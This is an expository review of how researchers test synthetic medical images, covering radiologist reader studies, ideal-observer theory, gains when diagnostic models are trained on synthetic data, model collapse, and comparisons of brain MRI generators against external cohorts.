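In a two-alternative forced-choice test, the reader sees a real and a synthetic image side by side and has to pick the real one, so guessing gives 50% however suspicious the reader is. *Observer-study-based approaches to quantitatively evaluate the realism of synthetic medical images* (Liu, Wolfe and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the reader mentally scores how real each image looks and picks the one with the higher score, the share of correct picks equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Both are the probability that a random real image scores higher than a random synthetic one.

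*Evaluating the Clinical Realism of Synthetic Chest X-Rays* (2020) tested X-rays from a GAN in grids and in pairs. Eight radiologists looked at grids of six images and judged 73% of the real images and 61% of the synthetic ones to be real. When shown a real and a synthetic image as a pair, they picked the real one 71% of the time. A common model assumes that how real an image seems to a reader varies along a bell curve, with the same spread for real and synthetic images. Given the grid results, that model predicts about 59% correct in pairs, so seeing the images side by side may have helped. But there were only 20 pairs, and the confidence interval for the 71% ran from 55% to 86%, which includes the predicted 59%.

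### What an ideal observer could prove

Liu and colleagues also asked what a score of 50% would prove if the reader were perfect. Their ideal observer knows how probable any image x is among real images, q_r(x), and among synthetic ones, q_s(x). It calculates the ratio q_r(x)/q_s(x) for both images in a pair and picks the one with the higher ratio. No other observer can do better. They show that its performance is approximately

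AUC ≈ ½ + ½ erf(√(2D)), where D = −log ∫ √(q_r(x) · q_s(x)) dx

Here erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1, and D is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So if an ideal observer scores 50%, the synthetic collection contains the same kinds of images as the real source, in the same proportions. That would show that the frequencies are correct, at least for the patients the real images came from.

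The formula is exact for two bell curves with the same spread, but its derivation drops higher-order terms that can matter in other cases. Suppose a model is perfect except that it omits an unmistakable subtype that makes up 5% of real images. The ideal observer is right whenever the real image shows the subtype and guesses the rest of the time, so it scores 0.05 + 0.95/2, or 52.5%, while the formula gives about 63%. The conclusion about a score of exactly 50% still holds.

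This example also shows that a seriously flawed model can come close to 50%. Even with a perfect observer, a study would need about 1,500 pairs to reduce its margin of error to 2.5 percentage points.

Nobody can build the ideal observer for real scans, because nobody knows the two distributions. Human readers also use far less of the information in an image than the ideal observer would. A radiologist who judges only by the smoothness of the bones will score 50% whenever synthetic bones are as smooth as real ones, even if the images differ in other ways. An earlier paper from the same group, *Observer study-based evaluation of a stochastic and physics-based method* (2021), inferred that two distributions were close if trained human readers scored 50%. The 2023 paper warns against using the ideal-observer result to interpret human scores, and the warning seems right.

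The 2023 paper also includes a human study, in which six experts, all co-authors, looked at 50 pairs of PET slices from patients with lung cancer and from a physics-based simulation. Their individual scores ranged from 44% to 58%, and together they were right in 164 of 300 choices, or 55%. If the choices were independent, the confidence interval is about 49% to 60%. The experts may have been guessing or doing slightly better than chance. An ideal observer's 52.5% for the model with a missing subtype also falls inside this range.

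*Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025) provides direct evidence that individual readers miss signs in the images that distinguish real from synthetic. Radiologists correctly identified 86% of real chest X-rays and 74% of synthetic ones. When they voted as a group, their accuracy rose to 96.7%.

### How often radiologists recognise synthetic images

One of the best-known reader studies, by Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues, appeared in *Radiology* in March 2026. It had three phases with 17 radiologists from six countries, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

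1. The radiologists assessed the quality of 154 X-rays of various body parts and gave diagnoses, without knowing that GPT-4o had generated half of the images. Seven of the 17 noticed unprompted that the set contained AI-generated images.
2. The researchers then told them, and asked them to label each image as real or synthetic. Average accuracy was 75% (confidence interval 68% to 81%).
3. On a new set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them from the RoentGen diffusion model, accuracy was 70% (62% to 78%).

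The first result, seven of 17, is the most relevant to ordinary practice, where nobody warns the reader, but the sample is small. The Medical Republic's *AI-generated x-rays now fool radiologists* reports that the researchers had vetted the images for large artefacts and obvious anatomical errors, so the images were better than the generator's typical output.

Readers' years of experience made no difference to how well they identified synthetic radiographs, although specialists in bones and joints did better than others. According to *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026), the readers' most common clues were overly smooth bones (47% of cases), uniform grain or noise (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%). Fractures in the synthetic images also looked suspiciously clean and often affected only one side of the bone.

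The researchers gave the same task to four general-purpose AI models. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher, says the best model scored 89% on the chest X-rays, while the radiologists averaged 70%. So those images contained evidence of their origin that most of the radiologists did not use.

*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer general-purpose models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Each model generated X-rays of four diseases, either from a text description alone or from the same description plus a real, normal X-ray of someone of similar age and the same sex. Four radiologists recognised 56.1% of the images made from text alone as synthetic, but 34.0% of those that started from a real X-ray. They also agreed with one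 another less about the images that started from a real X-ray (a kappa of 0.13 instead of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement).

An image generated from a real patient's X-ray keeps much of the original anatomy, projection and texture, so its realism is weak evidence about the disease, which the model added. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the diseases were correct, and the readers already knew which disease each image was supposed to show.

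After the first test, each radiologist saw the synthetic images of this second kind that they had missed, each paired with a real X-ray of the same disease. They picked out the synthetic image in 79.1% of pairs for OpenAI's model and 84.4% for Google's. Part of this improvement comes from the change in the test. In the first round, the readers labelled only about 38% of all images synthetic, although 80% were, so they must have let many doubtful ones pass. With pairs, they had to call one image synthetic. Under the bell-curve model, readers with their error rates would get roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of these pairs right even if the real X-ray gave them no new information. The actual scores were higher, so the comparison probably did help too.

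Cronshaw and Williams tested far more readers in a 2026 study in *Clinical Radiology*. AuntMinnie reports that 182 radiologists looked at 20 images from a diffusion model and ten real ones. They correctly identified 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones. Accuracy was 70% for CT, 77% for MRI, 88% for ultrasound and 91% for X-rays, though AuntMinnie says these differences were not statistically significant. According to EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*, radiologists with a relevant specialty were slightly more accurate than those without one (80.7% against 76.9%).

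Having many readers does not make up for having few images. The three most convincing fakes were all head CTs, which 24%, 43% and 59% of readers recognised as synthetic. Without those three, average accuracy on the synthetic images would have been about 81%. The low accuracy for CT may therefore reflect these three images more than CT in general.

Practice also affects how well doctors can tell synthetic images from real ones. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine cardiologists, none of whom had known what a GAN was, did no better than guessing on GAN-generated maps of blood flow in the heart muscle. On a second test, their average accuracy rose by about 20%.

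| Images | Synthetic images recognised | Real images recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN chest X-rays in grids, *Evaluating the Clinical Realism of Synthetic Chest X-Rays* | 39% | 73% | 56% |
| Chest X-rays, *Eyes Tell the Truth* | 74% | 86% | 80% |
| Chest X-rays from text, Wang and colleagues | 56% | 92% | 74% |
| Chest X-rays from a real normal one, Wang and colleagues | 34% | 92% | 63% |
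| Mixed scans, Cronshaw and Williams | 75% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-4o X-rays, Tordjman and colleagues | | | 75% |
| RoentGen chest X-rays, Tordjman and colleagues | | | 70% |
| Retinal photographs, Abidalkareem and colleagues | 41% | not reported | |

Radiologists make many mistakes on this task, but none of these averages is as low as 50%, so saying that they can't tell the difference is usually an exaggeration.

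### Looking real and showing the right disease

An image can look real and still show the wrong disease, or none. Some researchers therefore test realism separately from whether the image shows the intended finding. In *Synthetic Breast Ultrasound Images*, six readers first judged whether whole images and cropped lesions were real. In another study, they assigned each lesion a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast finding is, to check whether the model had produced the category requested.

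Xu, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow*, put both properties on one scale. They trained a GAN on microscope images of seven kinds of pancreatic tumour, and pathologists graded the results:

- 0: the image does not look real.
- 1: it looks real but does not show the stated subtype.
- 2: it shows the subtype but has flaws.
- 3: it represents the subtype well.

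An image of grade 1 could count as a complete success in a visual Turing test. The team also compared ordinary output with truncated output, made by moving each image halfway towards the average for its subtype in the model's internal representation. A pathologist who had not helped develop the model graded 70 ordinary, 70 truncated and 70 real images without knowing which was which.

| | Truncated | Not truncated | Real |
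|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 2.31 | 1.51 | 1.63 |
| Share graded 2 or 3 | 74% | 53% | 61% |
| Coverage | 0.61 | 0.78 | |
| FID | 29.1 | 6.6 | |

The pathologist preferred the truncated images and even graded them higher than real tissue, although they had a much worse FID and covered less of the variety in real tissue. Xu and colleagues don't conclude that the truncated images are better than real tissue, and a simpler explanation is that truncation produces textbook examples, which many patients' tumours don't resemble. The pathologist gave 39% of the real images a grade of 0 or 1, even though they came from the model's training set, so the model had probably learned from many images that did not clearly show their stated subtype.

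A definite diagnosis of one rare cancer requires two features, an undifferentiated carcinoma and giant cells that resemble bone-resorbing cells. Real images of this cancer had a mean grade of 1.90, but even the truncated synthetic images had a mean of only 1.20, close to the grade for an image that looks right but shows the wrong disease. These figures come from only ten images of each kind. The independent pathologist and a colleague who had worked on the model gave the same grade to just 52% of the synthetic images, though they agreed on whether an image reached grade 2 for 81% of them.

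In *Evaluating the clinical plausibility of generative AI-Synthesized imaging*, Bhattacharya, Garcia Camargo and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists to rate anatomy, disease and image quality separately. They compared their own models, which follow anatomical guidance, with standard ones, using data from 50 patients with chest X-rays and 20 with brain MRI. Their models' images scored 3.5 to 3.7 out of 4 for anatomy, 3.3 to 3.7 out of 4 for disease and 1.8 to 2.0 out of 2 for quality. The standard models' images looked plausible but frequently showed the anatomy or the disease incorrectly, and a single question about realism might not have revealed these errors.

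*Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) shows an even clearer difference between how realistic images look and how well they match the intended patient characteristics. Researchers generated pairs of carotid artery ultrasound images meant to differ in the patient's body mass index (BMI). An expert rated the images 4.00 out of 5 for plausibility but identified the intended difference in only 52.9% of 34 pairs, one pair more than expected from guessing. For age, the expert was correct on 66.7% of the pairs judged, but had set aside 14 of 50 as impossible to judge. BMI may be hard to see in any carotid scan, so the expert's accuracy on real pairs would help interpret the result.

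Besides the 41.3% detection rate in their retinal study, Abidalkareem and colleagues report an FID of 24.3 and say that a separately trained classifier assigned 89.4% of the synthetic images to the severity the developers had requested. They say that none of these results establishes that the lesions are clinically equivalent to real ones. Diabetic eye disease causes tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding, fatty deposits and new vessels, and nobody had checked these features individually. A classifier could also respond to the general appearance of a severe case even if the individual lesions are wrong.

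They propose having independent retinal specialists grade a blinded sample for overall severity and for each type of lesion, then measuring how well the specialists agree. Their own method depends less than many others on the lesions being correct, because it uses the synthetic images only in a training stage that does not use diagnostic labels.

### What expert judgement can support

A realism score compares synthetic images with one archive, whereas an experienced doctor can compare them with every patient he or she remembers. Expert review is therefore one of the few checks so far that draws on knowledge from outside the training data. Doctors can support the claim that a certain kind of finding occurs in patients, reject an individual image that shows something impossible, and help explain why a model fails. For example, Xu and colleagues first used images 512 pixels wide, then doubled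 the width after a pathologist pointed out that the images showed too little tissue to identify one of the tumours.

Doctors can review only a small share of a large collection. If an expert finds no fault in 100 randomly chosen images, the true rate of faulty images could still be about 3%, or 3,000 images in a collection of 100,000.

Reader studies seldom show how often a model generates each disease, because researchers usually fix the mix of diseases in advance. Xu and colleagues showed ten images of each subtype under each condition, and Wang and colleagues used 80 real cases of each disease. A reader who sees such a balanced set can't tell whether the model would otherwise generate one disease at a tenth of its real frequency.

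Expert judgement is also less dependable for rare diseases, because doctors have seen few cases. In the pancreatic study, synthetic images of the more common tumours tended to get higher grades. The model may have learned these tumours better because it had more examples, or the other tumours may be harder to recognise in a small piece of tissue. The grades can't distinguish between these explanations.

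Doctors cannot see some of the information in a scan. The AI model that outperformed the radiologists on chest X-rays evidently used signs that they had overlooked or could not see. A diagnostic model trained on synthetic images may pick up similar signs and wrongly associate them with disease, even if every radiologist found the images convincing.

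## What it shows when synthetic images improve a diagnostic model

Testing a diagnostic model on real patients can expose wrong associations that radiologists would not notice in the synthetic images. If a model trained on synthetic chest X-rays can then detect pneumonia in real people, it must have learned something true about pneumonia from them. The result depends on what the images contain, whether or not they look real.

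In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, models trained only on synthetic images recognised pneumonia, kidney stones and retinal detachment in real images. But a clinician could tell the synthetic chest X-rays from real ones with 76% accuracy, so synthetic images can be useful for training without being fully convincing.

### From usefulness to validity

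The inference from usefulness to validity is strongest when a model learns a diagnosis from synthetic images alone.

1. The model does better than chance on real patients whose scans played no part in building it or the generator.
2. It could have learned which appearances go with the disease only from the synthetic images and their labels.
3. The synthetic images therefore reproduce at least part of the relation between appearance and disease in those patients.

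This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the synthetic images resemble real patients. Suppose one feature averages 0 in healthy people and 2 in people with a disease, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A generator reproduces the healthy group accurately but exaggerates the disease, so its diseased images average 6. Almost no real patient has a value that high. A model trained on these images still learns that higher values mean disease, so it ranks real patients as well as a model trained on real images, with an AUC of 0.92 in both cases.

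The exaggeration does harm once the model has to make decisions. If the model puts its cut-off halfway between the two synthetic groups, at 3, it detects only 16% of real patients with the disease. A model trained on real images would put it at 1 and detect 84%. This error doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients, but it can show up in a calibration check, which tests whether, for example, about 30% of patients given a 30% probability of disease have it. In the study of general-purpose generators, calibration and clinical usefulness varied from task to task.

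*Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Mammograms* (2025) reports one of the smaller gaps between training on synthetic images alone and training on real ones. The researchers trained a latent diffusion model on a public archive of 5,000 mammography examinations, with 1,000 set aside for testing. They trained two identical classifiers, one on real mammograms and one on an equal number of synthetic ones. On the real test images, the classifier trained on real mammograms had an AUC of 0.82, and the one trained on synthetic mammograms had an AUC of 0.77. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so training on synthetic images achieved about 84% of the improvement over chance that training on real images did.

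That is good evidence that the synthetic mammograms contain real diagnostic information. It is weaker evidence about cancer, because the label "cancer" meant that a radiologist had rated the image as suspicious (BI-RADS 4 or 5). The researchers left out the uncertain category 3, which probably made the task easier. They generated each synthetic image from a map of the breast's outline and any lesion's position in a real mammogram. The number of cancers and their locations came from the archive, so the result doesn't show whether the generator would get them right unaided. The researchers also used the test set to decide which versions of the generator to keep, which may have made the synthetic images seem slightly more useful than they are.

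### What adding synthetic images to real ones can prove

Most developers train diagnostic models on a mix of real and synthetic images. This usually produces a better model than training on synthetic images alone, but it is weaker evidence that the synthetic images correspond to real patients, because everything accurate the model learned could have come from the real images.

Information theory also limits what such a gain can mean. If a generator learns only from an archive, then

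I(patients; synthetic images) ≤ I(patients; archive)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality, and it means that the generator can't add information about patients that the archive lacks. It can if it draws on something else, such as another hospital's scans or rules of anatomy that its developers programmed in.

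Synthetic images can still help because diagnostic models learn inefficiently from small archives. A large network trained on a few hundred scans tends to memorise incidental details, and varied extra images make this harder. Any technique that reduces such memorisation is called regularisation. Developers have long regularised models with simple alterations of real scans, such as mirror images.

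Wallace, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric*, compared the two approaches on retinal scans. They had 650 scans from 465 patients and wanted a model to outline the fluid that collects in the retina in some people with diabetes. Their GAN generated each synthetic scan and its outline together, as two colour channels of one picture. Because results vary from run to run, they trained the outlining model at least 30 times for each condition. They tested it on 95 scans not used to train either the GAN or the model.

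Adding mirror images improved the outlines, although they contained no new patients. Adding synthetic images as well improved the outlines further, until the gains levelled off. Synthetic images were also broadly more effective than mirroring, blurring or noise when the researchers used each method alone. The benefit therefore went beyond that of simple alterations, but it may still have come from better use of the same 465 patients.

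The experiment also tested whether FID predicts usefulness. Synthetic sets with a high FID hardly helped, those with a moderate FID helped at first but less as the researchers added more images, and those with the lowest FID helped most. But the same FID corresponded to different gains for synthetic images and simple alterations. The mirror images had an FID of 13.6, compared with 71.9 for the synthetic set used in the first experiment, yet the synthetic set still added some benefit. Wallace and colleagues suspect that images must differ enough from the originals to help.

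The average Dice score left out scans where neither the expert nor the model had marked any fluid. Only 28 of the 95 test scans came from patients with the condition, so the scores depend mainly on those 28.

Gains can also come from balancing the classes. In the one-feature example, suppose only 5% of the training images show the disease. A model that minimises total errors will set its cut-off at about 2.5 and detect 32% of patients with the disease. If the developer adds synthetic diseased images until the two classes are equal, the cut-off falls to 1 and the model detects 84%. False alarms also rise, from under 1% of healthy people to 16%, and the AUC stays at 0.92. Copies of the real diseased images would have the same effect. A developer who reports only the detection rate could mistake the increase for better diagnosis.

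### The 2026 review of 160 studies

*Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review published in *JMIR AI* in October, is the broadest summary of results. It covers 160 studies from January 2020 to September 2025, about three-quarters of which used GANs. The reviewers left out microscope images and scans translated from other scans.

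Training on synthetic images alone usually gave worse results than training on real ones. For outlining organs or lesions, the median change in the Dice score was −10.2%. These are relative changes, so a score of 0.80 would fall to about 0.72. Adding synthetic images to real ones usually helped:

| Measure | Meaning | Median relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of positive results that are correct | +7.8% |
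| F1 score | Combination of precision and recall | +5.5% |
| Recall | Share of people with the disease whom the model detects | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | Share of all results that are correct | +4.3% |
| AUC | Chance that a diseased case ranks above a healthy one | +4.0% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the disease whom the model clears | +1.5% |
| Dice score | Overlap between the model's outline and the correct one | +1.2% |

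Class balancing alone would raise recall, lower specificity and leave the AUC unchanged. Recall, specificity and AUC all rose, which suggests that something else contributed, although each median comes from a different mix of studies. Regularisation remains a plausible explanation. The table compares synthetic additions with the original real images, not with the same images plus mirrored or rotated copies, so it can't show how much of the gain a developer could have achieved with those simpler methods.

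The smaller gain in Dice scores fits the view that images must meet stricter requirements to be useful for outlining. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues suggest that lesion borders must be accurate and that image and label must match exactly, but they say future studies should test this directly.

The medians give every result equal weight, however few patients it came from, and one study could supply several results. More than 80% of the studies did not fully report their sample sizes and the variation in their results, so the reviewers could not do a meta-analysis. They judged 60 studies (38%) to be at low risk of bias, 67 to raise some concerns and 33 to raise high concern. These ratings are rough, because the two reviewers initially agreed on only 55% of them. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a method that failed, which would push the medians up.

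Poor separation between the data used for generation and for validation, one of the reviewers' concerns, could make a diagnostic model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a team trains its generator on a whole archive and only then sets some patients aside for testing. If the generator copies training images, as Dar and colleagues found that diffusion models often do, near-copies of the test patients' images can end up in the diagnostic model's training set. The model then does well on those patients because it has in effect already seen them.

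Some results are less encouraging than the review's medians. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, compared classifiers trained on 5,000 real chest X-rays with classifiers trained on 5,000 synthetic ones. On 500 real test images, the classifiers trained on synthetic images had an AUC 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for both fractures and fluid around the lungs. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones slightly improved results for some diagnoses and worsened them for others.

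The test set included few patients with uncommon findings. If 2% of the 500 patients had a fracture, there would be only ten fracture cases, and an AUC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.09, so a difference of 0.08 could easily be chance. The same problem affects many of the favourable results, but readers of the review can't tell which ones because so few studies reported their uncertainty.

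### Shared bias and hidden harm

A held-out test set doesn't reveal errors shared by the whole archive. Suppose most of an archive's X-rays of collapsed lungs also show the drain that doctors insert to treat them. A generator will learn to draw the drain, and a diagnostic model may learn to rely on it. The model will then do well on the held-out patients but fail on untreated patients, who need it most.

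A better average can also hide harm to a subgroup. Suppose 5% of patients with a disease have an unusual subtype, and a model detects 80% of ordinary cases and 70% of the subtype, or 79.5% overall. The developer then trains the model on additional synthetic images that contain only ordinary cases. It now detects 84% of ordinary cases but only 40% of the subtype. The overall rate rises to 81.8%, even though the model misses 60% of subtype patients, up from 30%.

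Developers may generate synthetic data for a group that has too few patients. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, give the example of generating 1,000 synthetic patient records from ten Native American people. Their argument covers tables of health data and excludes images, but the statistical problem is the same for scans. The thousand records still describe the variety among ten people, and anyone who analysed them as a thousand independent patients would calculate standard errors about ten times too small. Koul and colleagues suggest that one criterion for trusting synthetic data should be that sensitivity in under-represented groups drops by no more than 5%.

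The strongest evidence that synthetic images can help under-represented groups comes from Ktena and colleagues' *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024). They trained diffusion models on chest X-rays, photographs of skin and microscope images of tissue, then used the models to produce more examples of under-represented conditions and groups. Adding these to the real images made diagnostic models more accurate in all three areas. It also improved accuracy for under-represented groups, and the benefit was greatest on data from sources other than the training data.

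These results answer two of the objections to evidence from usefulness. A gain at another hospital can't come only from the training archive's peculiarities, and separate results for each group would reveal a harm that the average hides. But the gain could still come from regularisation or balancing. If a model relies on a hospital's staining method to recognise a tumour, training it on varied synthetic images may reduce that reliance even if the images show no tissue that any patient has. This matters to someone who wants to learn about patients from the images, though hardly to a developer who wants a fairer model.

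*FairDiffusion* (2025), which Folguera-Profitós and colleagues cite as an example of fairness-aware synthesis, tries to make the generator's image quality more equal across patient groups. Equal quality would remove one reason diagnosis is less accurate for some groups, but a small group's images could all be good and still lack variety.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in a *European Radiology* study, summarised in OC Academy's *Why Synthetic Radiomics Data Fails Clinical Validation*. They used three models on 50 public datasets to generate tables of synthetic radiomic measurements, not images. They then tested whether five quality scores predicted how much the synthetic data would help in external validation. Better scores correlated moderately with larger gains across all the results, but the correlation disappeared within the results of any one generator.

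The study calls this an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern between groups also holds within each group. One generator may have both better quality scores and larger gains than another, so scores and gains correlate overall. But once a developer has chosen a generator, an unusually good score on a new dataset is no reason to expect an unusually large gain. Choosing the generator by its quality scores even gave worse results than training on real data alone. García-Hidalgo's team simulated the external validation, so their result is weaker evidence than a test at new hospitals would be.

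The finding doesn't contradict the retinal experiment, where lower FID went with larger gains. Wallace and colleagues compared differently trained GANs, some of them poor, on one dataset. A score that separates poor generators from good ones may not predict a single generator's results on 50 datasets.

### Repeated training on synthetic images

Synthetic images that help one model may harm later ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when each new generative model learns from the output of the one before. In what they call model collapse, the models first lose the rare cases and eventually produce output with little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

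Chance alone can erase a rare finding, even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training set. Suppose one X-ray in a training set of 5,000 shows the finding. The next 5,000 images will contain one such X-ray on average, but there is a 37% chance that they contain none, in which case no later model can bring the finding back. The chance that it has disappeared after four generations is about 69%. If five X-rays show the finding at the start, that chance falls to about 15%, and for a finding with hundreds of examples it is practically zero.

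More common findings can still appear less and less often if the models are imperfect. If each model produces a finding at only 70% of the rate in the images it was trained on, the finding drops to 70% of its original frequency after one generation and 24% after four.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that these experiments discard the real data after the first generation, which developers don't need to do. If developers keep the real data and add each generation's output to the pool, the errors stop building up. For linear regression, the paper proves that the expected error grows in proportion to the number of generations when new data replace old, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error when data accumulate. The error stays bounded because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool. The second batch is half of the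 pool and the third is a third, so their contributions to the squared error shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a series with a finite sum. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with language models and with generators of images and molecules.

Keeping the real data prevents a rare finding from vanishing altogether, but the finding still becomes rarer in the combined data if the generators consistently fail to produce it. If 5% of 1,000 real scans show a subtype and a developer adds 4,000 synthetic scans without it, the subtype's share falls to 1%. The regression proof doesn't cover this case because its errors are random, and consistently omitting a subtype is a systematic error.

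He and colleagues tested repeated training on chest X-rays. Over four generations without real images, the FID rose from 22.9 to 115.9, and the share of men rose from 53% to 70%. Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pneumonia became much less common, and lung opacity became increasingly rare. The frequency of enlarged hearts, partial lung collapse and fluid around the lungs stayed fairly stable.

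This looks like the predicted loss of rare cases, but lung opacity is a label for many kinds of abnormality, so rarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. He and colleagues also used predicted disease probabilities to judge which findings were present, and a classifier may fail to recognise pneumonia in a badly degraded image even if the generator still depicted it. The images became less useful for training either way, but they support the claim about rare cases only if the finding was actually lost.

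Replacing part of each generation's training set with real images slowed the decline. After four generations, the distribution of ages was off from the real one by 10.3 years with no real images, 10.5 with 25% real, 8.6 with 50% and 7.6 with 75%. Generating up to five times as many synthetic images barely helped. Filtering out poor synthetic images improved the FID of the 25% mixture by 40%, which brought it close to that of the unfiltered 50% mixture. Small differences between these strategies may not mean much, since three series of models trained without real images ended with FIDs of about 98, 116 and 192.

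These mixtures are only a partial test of the reply by Gerstgrasser's team, because He and colleagues fixed the share of real images instead of letting all the data accumulate. The results do agree with the reply on one point, that protection came from real images and not from additional synthetic ones.

Real images may not be enough if their labels come from a model. In another experiment, He and colleagues always used real chest X-rays but trained each report-writing model on reports written by the previous one. After four generations, the share of reports that found nothing acute in patients with serious disease had risen from 13.3% to 40.3%. The general decline is clearer than its details, because the paper's figures for collapsed lungs conflict. In one passage, detection falls from 82% to 30%, but in another, the models report the condition in 95% of all images.

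Model collapse is currently a more immediate danger for medical text than for scans. He and colleagues note that 31.5% of American hospitals had already deployed generative AI in clinical work, where it adds reports and summaries to patients' records. A synthetic scan would usually enter a later training set because a developer put it there, so clear labelling would prevent most accidental reuse.

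### Evaluation from held-out scans to clinical use

Jin and colleagues, who argued that realism can't establish that an image corresponds to real patients, also say that developers should not claim synthetic images are useful beyond the scope of their evaluation. Testing a model on held-out scans from one archive supports a claim about that archive. Wider claims need further kinds of tests, each covering something the previous one did not.

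| Evaluation | What a good result adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients from the same archive | The model learned more than its training images | Whether it relies on peculiarities of the archive |
| Patients from other hospitals | What it learned holds elsewhere | Whether doctors would decide better with it |
| Doctors reading past cases with the model | Doctors can make use of its output | Whether this holds in routine work |
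| A trial with current patients | The model improves diagnosis or health | Rare failures, and later changes in patients or scanners |
| Monitoring after deployment | The model still works, and rare failures come to light | How it would have done without synthetic images |

We learn the most about the synthetic images from testing the model at other hospitals, because this is the first test it can't pass by relying on the biases of the archive it was trained on. Later evaluations matter more for patients but reveal less about the images, because their results also depend on the real training scans, the doctors and how the hospital uses the model. A model could therefore succeed in a trial even if its synthetic training images were useless.

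Developers can separate the two questions by running the same evaluations on a second model, trained on the same real scans with ordinary alterations and balanced classes but no synthetic images. The difference in performance between the two models then measures what the synthetic images contributed. This comparison costs little with stored scans but would be expensive in a trial, which would need many more patients to detect a difference of a few per cent.

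Monitoring has the best chance of finding a subtype missing from both the archive and the synthetic images, because it includes everyone who comes to the hospital. But it works only if the hospital follows up the patients the model cleared. Those patients usually have no biopsy, so a missed cancer may not appear in the records until it causes symptoms or shows up on a later scan.

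## Comparing synthetic images with patients outside the training data

When a diagnostic model improves at a new hospital, the improvement may come from the real scans in its training data. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by comparing the synthetic images directly with an external cohort, meaning patients from hospitals or studies that contributed no training data. Brain MRI suits such comparisons because many collections are public and software can measure brain regions automatically.

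### How far apart real datasets are

In *MedForj*, Remedios, Carass and colleagues trained six generators of 3D brain MRI on 72,659 scans of 38,174 people from 36 public datasets. They held back about 10% of the people in those datasets, as well as two whole datasets: an Australian study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease (673 people aged 60 or over) and a Polish study of healthy adults aged 18 to 35 (136 people).

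Before scoring any synthetic image, they computed the FID between sets of real scans. It was 0.09 between the training scans and held-out scans from the same datasets, 9.66 between the training and external scans, and 9.93 between the held-out and external scans.

Neither the held-out people nor the external ones were in the training data, but the held-out people came from the same studies as the training data, with the same scanners and recruitment rules. Whether synthetic images match real ones therefore depends heavily on which real images are used for the comparison. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two collections, measured this way, is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. A generator with an FID of 0.09 from the training scans would therefore have an FID between 7.9 and 11.6 from the external scans.

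The actual generators had higher FIDs. Rectified flow, a relative of diffusion, had the lowest FID from the training scans, 13.27, and a model based on flow matching had 19.34. Against the external scans, their FIDs were 28.27 and 29.02. Rectified flow's lead fell from about six points to less than one, so a developer who needed images of new patients would have learned little from the first comparison.

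Two real datasets can show a gap even if similar people have the same anatomy in both. Suppose the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, average 20 ml in younger people and 45 ml in older people everywhere. A dataset with 70% older people then averages 37.5 ml, and one with 90% averages 42.5 ml. Researchers can remove this difference by comparing people of the same age, but different scanners could still produce a gap. Remedios and colleagues report FID only for the two external studies combined, so their figures can't be used to separate these causes.

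*FlowLet* (2026), which presents another brain MRI generator, similarly compares real scans with each other. It measures how far a held-out subset and a second real cohort were from the pooled real scans. Neither distance was zero, but the paper reports that the synthetic scans were further from the pooled scans than either real set was.

An external cohort also has gaps. The two studies used for MedForj include nobody between the ages of 36 and 59, and one of them recruited people for research on Alzheimer's disease. A poor match with these people counts against the claim that a generator represents patients in general, but a good match would not show how common any kind of brain is in a whole population.

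### Comparing measured anatomy

In *WASABI*, Jafrasteh, Peng and colleagues (2025) proposed a score based on anatomy instead of network features. A program called SynthSeg outlines the regions of each brain and measures their volumes. The researchers average the left and right sides to get 52 volumes per brain, then divide each by the volume inside the skull to correct for head size. They then apply the Fréchet formula to these volumes.

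WASABI was first tested on real scans from ADNI, a large study of Alzheimer's disease. The tests compared healthy people with people who had mild cognitive impairment, healthy people with people who had Alzheimer's, and men with women. The baseline was a random split of the healthy people into two groups. WASABI separated all three comparisons from the random split. FID, computed with a medical network, gave values for mild impairment and for sex that overlapped heavily with those for the random split. FID could therefore miss a difference in anatomy as large as the one between men's and women's brains.

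The researchers then measured how far several sets of real and synthetic scans were from 1,000 scans in UK Biobank, a British study of people aged 40 to 69. By FID, scans from a generator trained on UK Biobank were closer than real scans of healthy ADNI participants, but by WASABI, the ADNI scans were closer than those from any generator.

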